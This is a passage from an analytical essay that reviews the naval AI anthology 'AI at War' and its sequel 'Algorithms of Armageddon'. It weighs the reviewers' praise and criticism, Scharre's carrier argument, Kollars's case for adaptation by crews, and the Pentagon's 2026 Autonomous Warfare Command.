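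Scharre blames the culture of naval aviation. Hoffman reports that Scharre sympathises with pilots, who build their lives around flying, and says uninhabited aircraft "strike at the very core of their identity". But he thinks their resistance has put the Navy decades behind in its ability to attack a well-defended enemy. Even with a fixed budget, he writes, giving up at least one carrier to pay for uninhabited aircraft would be "far more sensible" than continuing to build $13 billion ships without the planes to make them useful.

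His argument about priorities is strong, because a carrier is only as useful as the aircraft it can send to the target. The cultural explanation is less complete. The Journal of Cyber Policy reviewer says the contributors expect congressional pork-barrelling, influential contractors and rivalry between the services to shape what the Navy buys. These would protect carriers even if the pilots changed their minds.

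There is also a technical reason for caution, which relates to the directive that Scharre helped to write. An uninhabited aircraft deep in enemy territory may lose its radio link. If people have already chosen a fixed target, the aircraft can continue its mission much as a cruise missile would. If the target is a mobile launcher that has moved since take-off, the aircraft must either return or choose a target itself. Scharre's proposal is easiest to defend for fixed targets, but a sophisticated enemy would make many of its most important weapons mobile.

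Robert Work thought central direction would speed up slow progress. In his keynote at the 2019 conference, which was separate from his contribution to the book, he proposed something like a bureau of autonomy or an advanced technology panel to close the gap with China. "You are never going to do this by decentralizing innovation," he said, according to the U.S. Naval War College. He did not think decentralised efforts could produce urgent change on a large scale.

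Nina Kollars considers how AI could help front-line personnel with surveillance and reconnaissance, and argues that real innovation will come from people solving the problems in front of them. Garbee says Kollars's chapter uses a hypothetical situation in the manner of *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, a British military classic in which a young officer repeatedly dreams the same small battle and learns from his mistakes. Hoffman says she fears that a top-down programme or a closed system would stop sailors and marines from improvising under fire and sharing what they find. She wants designers to support "'in stride' adaptation" by the people doing the fighting.

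Hoffman praises the chapter but thinks Kollars may underestimate how creative AI programs can be. His reservation is stronger since 2022, now that language models can draft plans and suggest solutions to unfamiliar problems. It does not refute her argument, because a creative program still has to learn what has gone wrong on a particular boat, and the crew will usually know first. Language models could even help her cause, since a sailor who can describe a problem in ordinary words may be able to adapt a tool without waiting for a programmer, if the system is open enough to allow it.

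The other main dispute is whether useful change comes from the top or from users, and in 2026 the Pentagon sided with Work. In July, *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, reporting directly to the top. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It will bring together drone efforts now scattered across the services. Congress still has to authorise it, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law came in time.

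The plan includes only part of what Scharre wanted. Its stated mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. That favours large numbers of cheap drones over a sophisticated aircraft for a carrier. But the memo also requires the project's staff to direct the services on career fields and ratings (enlisted specialities) for robotics. If pilots resist uninhabited aircraft because flying is central to their identity, sailors whose careers depend on robots could change the Navy's culture more effectively than an argument about budgets.

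The plan also takes some account of Kollars's concerns. The same mission statement refers to the need to "operationalize adaptation", and the project's second-in-command, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who led the development of unmanned systems for naval special warfare. His enlisted rank and background make him close to the kind of practitioner she has in mind, but his appointment does not guarantee that a crew at sea will be allowed to alter its software. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

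Central direction and local adaptation can coexist if they have different jobs. Only a central body can buy drones by the thousand, pay for shared data or make different manufacturers' machines work together, but it needs users to discover that a recognition program mistakes local fishing boats for patrol craft. Kollars's freedom to adapt conflicts most with the directive's demand for testing when software controls a weapon, because a crew that rewrites the program in combat is no longer using the version that passed. There is less conflict over the surveillance tools in her scenario, since the directive covers only weapons and a crew could change how a tool sorts its pictures without directly changing what a missile will hit. Even so, a captain may decide to fire based on a picture that a sailor has re-sorted.

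## How reviewers received the book and what its editors wrote next

Most reviewers liked *AI at War*, and the most enthusiastic praised its scepticism about AI. Hoffman called it the most important book on the topic since *Army of None*, Scharre's study of autonomous weapons. This compliment is slightly weaker than it sounds, because *Army of None* came out in 2018, so Hoffman was comparing about four years of books, and Scharre also wrote one of the three chapters Hoffman thought were best.

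In Hoffman's three favourite chapters, Scharre criticises the Navy's aviators, Kollars criticises top-down programmes, and Aycock and Glenney criticise the idea that winning at Go prepares a machine for war. Hoffman concedes that the book offers no roadmap, but thinks it clearly identifies the obstacles facing the Navy. He sees danger both in rushing into new technology and in letting rivals get ahead. He recommends several chapters for officers' courses and thinks the other services would learn as much from the book as the Navy would.

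The reviewer for The Naval Review valued the contributors' regular reminders that AI should add to a commander's control of his forces and must not distract him when an enemy is deceiving, jamming or hacking them. The reviewer also praised how the editors linked the chapters, and called the book "one of the best volumes on the subject". The reviewer was more certain than Hoffman about AI's future in naval warfare, describing it as an inevitable step and expecting it to help with everything from personnel and maintenance to combat.

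The *National Defense* reviewer thought the editors' remark about hype set the tone for an "unflinching look" at what AI can and cannot do for sailors. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* reviewer argued that the Navy needs a coherent AI strategy because new equipment will bring AI into the service every year, whether or not planners want it. The reviewer added that leaders who do not understand the technology will waste the money they spend on it. The same reviewer compared reading the book to attending a symposium with 18 panels, and admitted that it was "slow-going in places".

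These reviewers drew on different parts of the book but agreed that it was realistic, which makes their verdict more believable. However, most of them wrote for military readers, and Hoffman works at the National Defense University. People in defence circles are well placed to judge whether a chapter describes the Navy accurately, but are less likely to catch a mistake about machine learning. None of the reviews tests the book's technical claims.

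### The reservations

Garbee enjoyed the book but noted that its authors "rarely draw concrete conclusions" and mostly raise points for later discussion and research. This is fair to the collection as a whole. For example, Work wanted innovation directed from the centre, while Kollars wanted it to come from the crews, and readers are left to choose between them. The criticism is less fair to some individual chapters, such as Scharre's, which proposed giving up at least one aircraft carrier.

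Garbee also considered a harsher charge, that the book exists to justify funding for what he calls the "military-digital complex". He rejected this as unfair because the authors support more investment "in a measured way" and explain the limits of current technology. But he recalled that people in the 1990s attached the word "joint" to every possible military task, and he was wary of the same happening with "AI".

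Laird found the book well worth reading, but thought new machines would disappoint unless the Navy first changed how it fights. He gave the example of the new Second Fleet in Norfolk, Virginia, which was building its methods around mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. He expected autonomous systems to strengthen such a fleet later. He also wanted the Navy to make better use of what it already had, such as F-35 fighters hunting in "wolfpacks" of eight. He was unimpressed by long-range forecasts and asked how well the forecasters of 2019 had predicted 2020.

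Contributors Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark had already made much the same point. They wrote that the Pentagon must "co-develop C2 processes that can operate a more disaggregated force", which means working out how to command a force of smaller units while building it. Laird recommended their chapter. They differ from him only over the order, and their order seems more practical because a staff cannot settle how to command twenty recombinable units until it knows how quickly the software can assign them.

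That sentence by Schramm and Clark remains in public view mainly because Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, mocked it in a review on his website. He found the book "overflowing with praise" for everything to do with computers, with "a few warnings" in between. He asked who could argue with sentences like these. He quoted another from the same chapter, about communications and "C2 hierarchy", and then a note by Aycock and Glenney on when officials first used the term "all domain". He suspected that nobody outside the community of specialists cared. He was also unimpressed by the forty pages of bibliography.

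Van Creveld then described how he got his copy. He received a computer-printed note that a parcel was waiting at his local post office in Israel. Anyone who wanted to send something there now had to book an appointment with a phone app. Several people, most of them elderly, did not know what to do, and a few were close to tears because the overworked staff could not help them. Van Creveld only had to collect his parcel, but the electronic pen for signing the screen was missing, so he used his finger to draw an X, the traditional mark of people who cannot write.

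His complaint about the prose is justified, at least for the sentences he quotes, but his complaint about the praise is much weaker. The note he mocks comes from Aycock and Glenney's sceptical chapter, yet he never mentions their argument or the doubts about trustworthy AI in McLemore and Clark's chapter.

He is more accurate about the premise that the contributors share. They are sceptical about what AI can do now, but much less sceptical about whether the Navy should pursue it. He notes that the promised benefits always depend on funding, and no reviewer mentions a contributor who wanted the Navy to spend less on AI. Even Aycock and Glenney asked for better systems.

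The post office story is a good example of a problem that Kollars raises, although it proves nothing about warships. The system's designers assumed that every customer had a phone and that the pen would stay where they put it. When those assumptions failed, the staff had no time to help, and van Creveld got his parcel only because the screen happened to work with a finger. Kollars wanted designers to leave room for that kind of improvisation on purpose.

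### Endorsements and scholarly use

The publisher's page quotes van Creveld calling the book "crammed with information" and "well and solidly produced". Both phrases come from the last lines of his post office story, which the page omits. It also leaves out Garbee's remark about conclusions and Laird's warning about machines. It even leaves out Hoffman's ranking, which would have advertised the book better than any other reviewer's comment.

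The endorsements on the same page are weaker evidence than the reviews, since publishers request them to sell books and print only the favorable ones. John Lehman, a former Secretary of the Navy, praised the editors' clear prose. The political scientist Joseph Nye said the essays removed the hype around AI's role in naval warfare. John Jackson, who held a chair at the Naval War College, where Tangredi also works, called the book an "instant classic" that would generate more of the needed debate than any other book in recent decades.

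Scholars have made more modest use of the book. Hunter and Bowen's article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, one of the sharpest academic attacks on AI in command, cites it in two notes, both of which give "Changing" in the subtitle as "Challenging". One note cites the editors' introduction alongside an article by Maaike Verbruggen on what computers still cannot do. In the other, Hunter and Bowen side with Aycock and Glenney against Kenneth Payne and John Arquilla, who are more hopeful about military AI, though they consider even Aycock and Glenney too optimistic. Van Creveld, by contrast, took the book as praise of computers.

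### *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024)

Tangredi and Galdorisi wrote their next book, *Algorithms of Armageddon: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Wars*, themselves instead of editing other people's chapters. The Naval Institute Press published it in March 2024. It is a little over half as long as *AI at War* and covers all of warfare. In The Naval Review, Chris O'Flaherty (2025) called it "a rather good sequel" and quoted its central claim that the United States "is losing the AI arms race" and needs an extraordinary effort to catch up.

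The tone clearly changed between the 2021 book and its editors' 2024 book. In 2021 the editors introduced AI as the most hyped technology of the past two decades, and the publisher promised "a balanced and practical understanding" of it. The publisher's description of the 2024 book opened with the fear that American leaders may not realise they are already in a race with authoritarian powers. In *Preparing Today for Tomorrow’s AI Wars*, Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, quotes the authors calling their book "a frightening polemic", though they also promise a "detailed and impartial picture". Gerstell says the final chapters imagine how a third world war might begin, including a scenario that opens with a massive Chinese missile attack, started by AI, on American ships in the Pacific.

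The editors' opinions had changed less than their tone. They had already used the title for their June 2021 paper, which warned about Chinese and Russian investment. *AI at War* included that warning alongside the views of about thirty other contributors, several of whom worried more about AI failing than about a rival getting it first. The warning was more prominent when the editors wrote alone, without those other views.

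Some of the earlier caution about AI remains. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24-19 ~ OODDA, Flux, and the Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024), a wargamer's blog review, describes a chapter in which the authors add a second D, for doubt, to Boyd's OODA loop. They argue that a person decides, doubts and only then acts, and that AI has not shown it can doubt. They imagine a human chess player who brings out a checkerboard. Another person could switch games, but the chess program would not recognise the new one, and they wrote that nobody had built an AI system that could.

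That example is out of date, because general-purpose language models can recognise checkers and discuss its rules without special training. The claim about doubt also needs qualifying, since the confidence level that the same authors wanted a targeting system to display in 2021 is at least a crude form of doubt. But they seem to want a commander to be able to question his whole plan, and a confidence score for one target does not give a machine that ability.

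Robert Work, who had contributed to *AI at War*, wrote the new book's foreword. According to Rocky Mountain Navy, he did not agree with every conclusion but fully shared the authors' main concern, which was that people will use AI to control other people, not that AI will control humanity. Tangredi's 2021 chapter on authoritarian states had dealt with the same danger. O'Flaherty gives a wartime example, in which an occupying army could issue every citizen of a defeated country with a mobile phone and adapt the software that China uses to monitor and score its own people.

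It is harder to establish whether the United States is losing. Gerstell quotes a more careful version of the claim, that America will not be the future leader "if current trends continue". A country can still be ahead while its lead shrinks, so both versions can be true, but they warrant different degrees of alarm. Kevin Boyce (2025), reviewing the book for the US Army War College, wrote that America must master these algorithms "to remain dominant", which implies that it has not yet fallen behind. The US military's heavy use of Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran also fits badly with the idea that it cannot get AI into service, but does not show how far China has come.

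Reviewing the 2025 edition, Syed Ahmed Ali of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad found few sources from Chinese or Russian officials and officers. This gap matters because any claim that one side is behind requires evidence about both. Ali also found no discussion of nuclear deterrence or of the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why an algorithm gave a particular answer. He thought the book a good introduction for beginners and recommended other titles to readers who already know the subject.

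Reviewers also questioned the authors' explanation for America's trouble, including their complaint that Silicon Valley is ambivalent about defence. Gerstell thought this complaint dated, because investors were by then eagerly backing start-ups that wanted to sell to the Pentagon, and larger companies had become less reluctant after Russia invaded Ukraine. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its safeguards shows that some reluctance survived, though it concerned particular uses. Catherine Batch, in a favourable review for the *Australian Army Journal*, emphasised another of the authors' points, that small American companies with good technology cannot win defence contracts because the rules suit large, established contractors. The Pentagon could fix that by rewriting its own rules, but it would have to persuade or compel a company that does not want the work.

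The authors seem inconsistent on arms control. According to Gerstell, they would prefer a global treaty that limits the first use of AI weapons and keeps lethal ones under human control, yet one of the five points they urge on the public is that treaties cannot effectively constrain AI. They may want an effective treaty but not expect to get one. O'Flaherty had a narrower legal complaint, that some of what they say about the laws of war differs from British teaching.

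In an extract from *Choice*, a magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, the reviewer writes that the authors fear other people will use AI to control Americans, "but we can also use AI to fool ourselves". A race makes this second danger worse. Testing never reveals every fault, and promoters raise expectations faster than engineers can meet them. The Central Command staff who expected too much of Maven before the Minab strike made this kind of mistake.

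The most recent review of the editors' next book appeared in March 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*. Ana P., a CIA analyst, praised the authors' storytelling and their short history of AI, and objected only that they tried to cover too much. This made some chapters "chaotic and disjointed" and left little room for how America's allies approach AI or how the military and industry could work together. The book covers the history of AI, the laws of war, two rival powers and a third world war in 256 pages, whereas *AI at War* had 464 pages and more than thirty contributors for naval warfare alone. The analyst found the second-to-last chapter the clearest. In it, the authors stop surveying the field and argue that the United States will lose the AI race unless it makes a direct effort to win.
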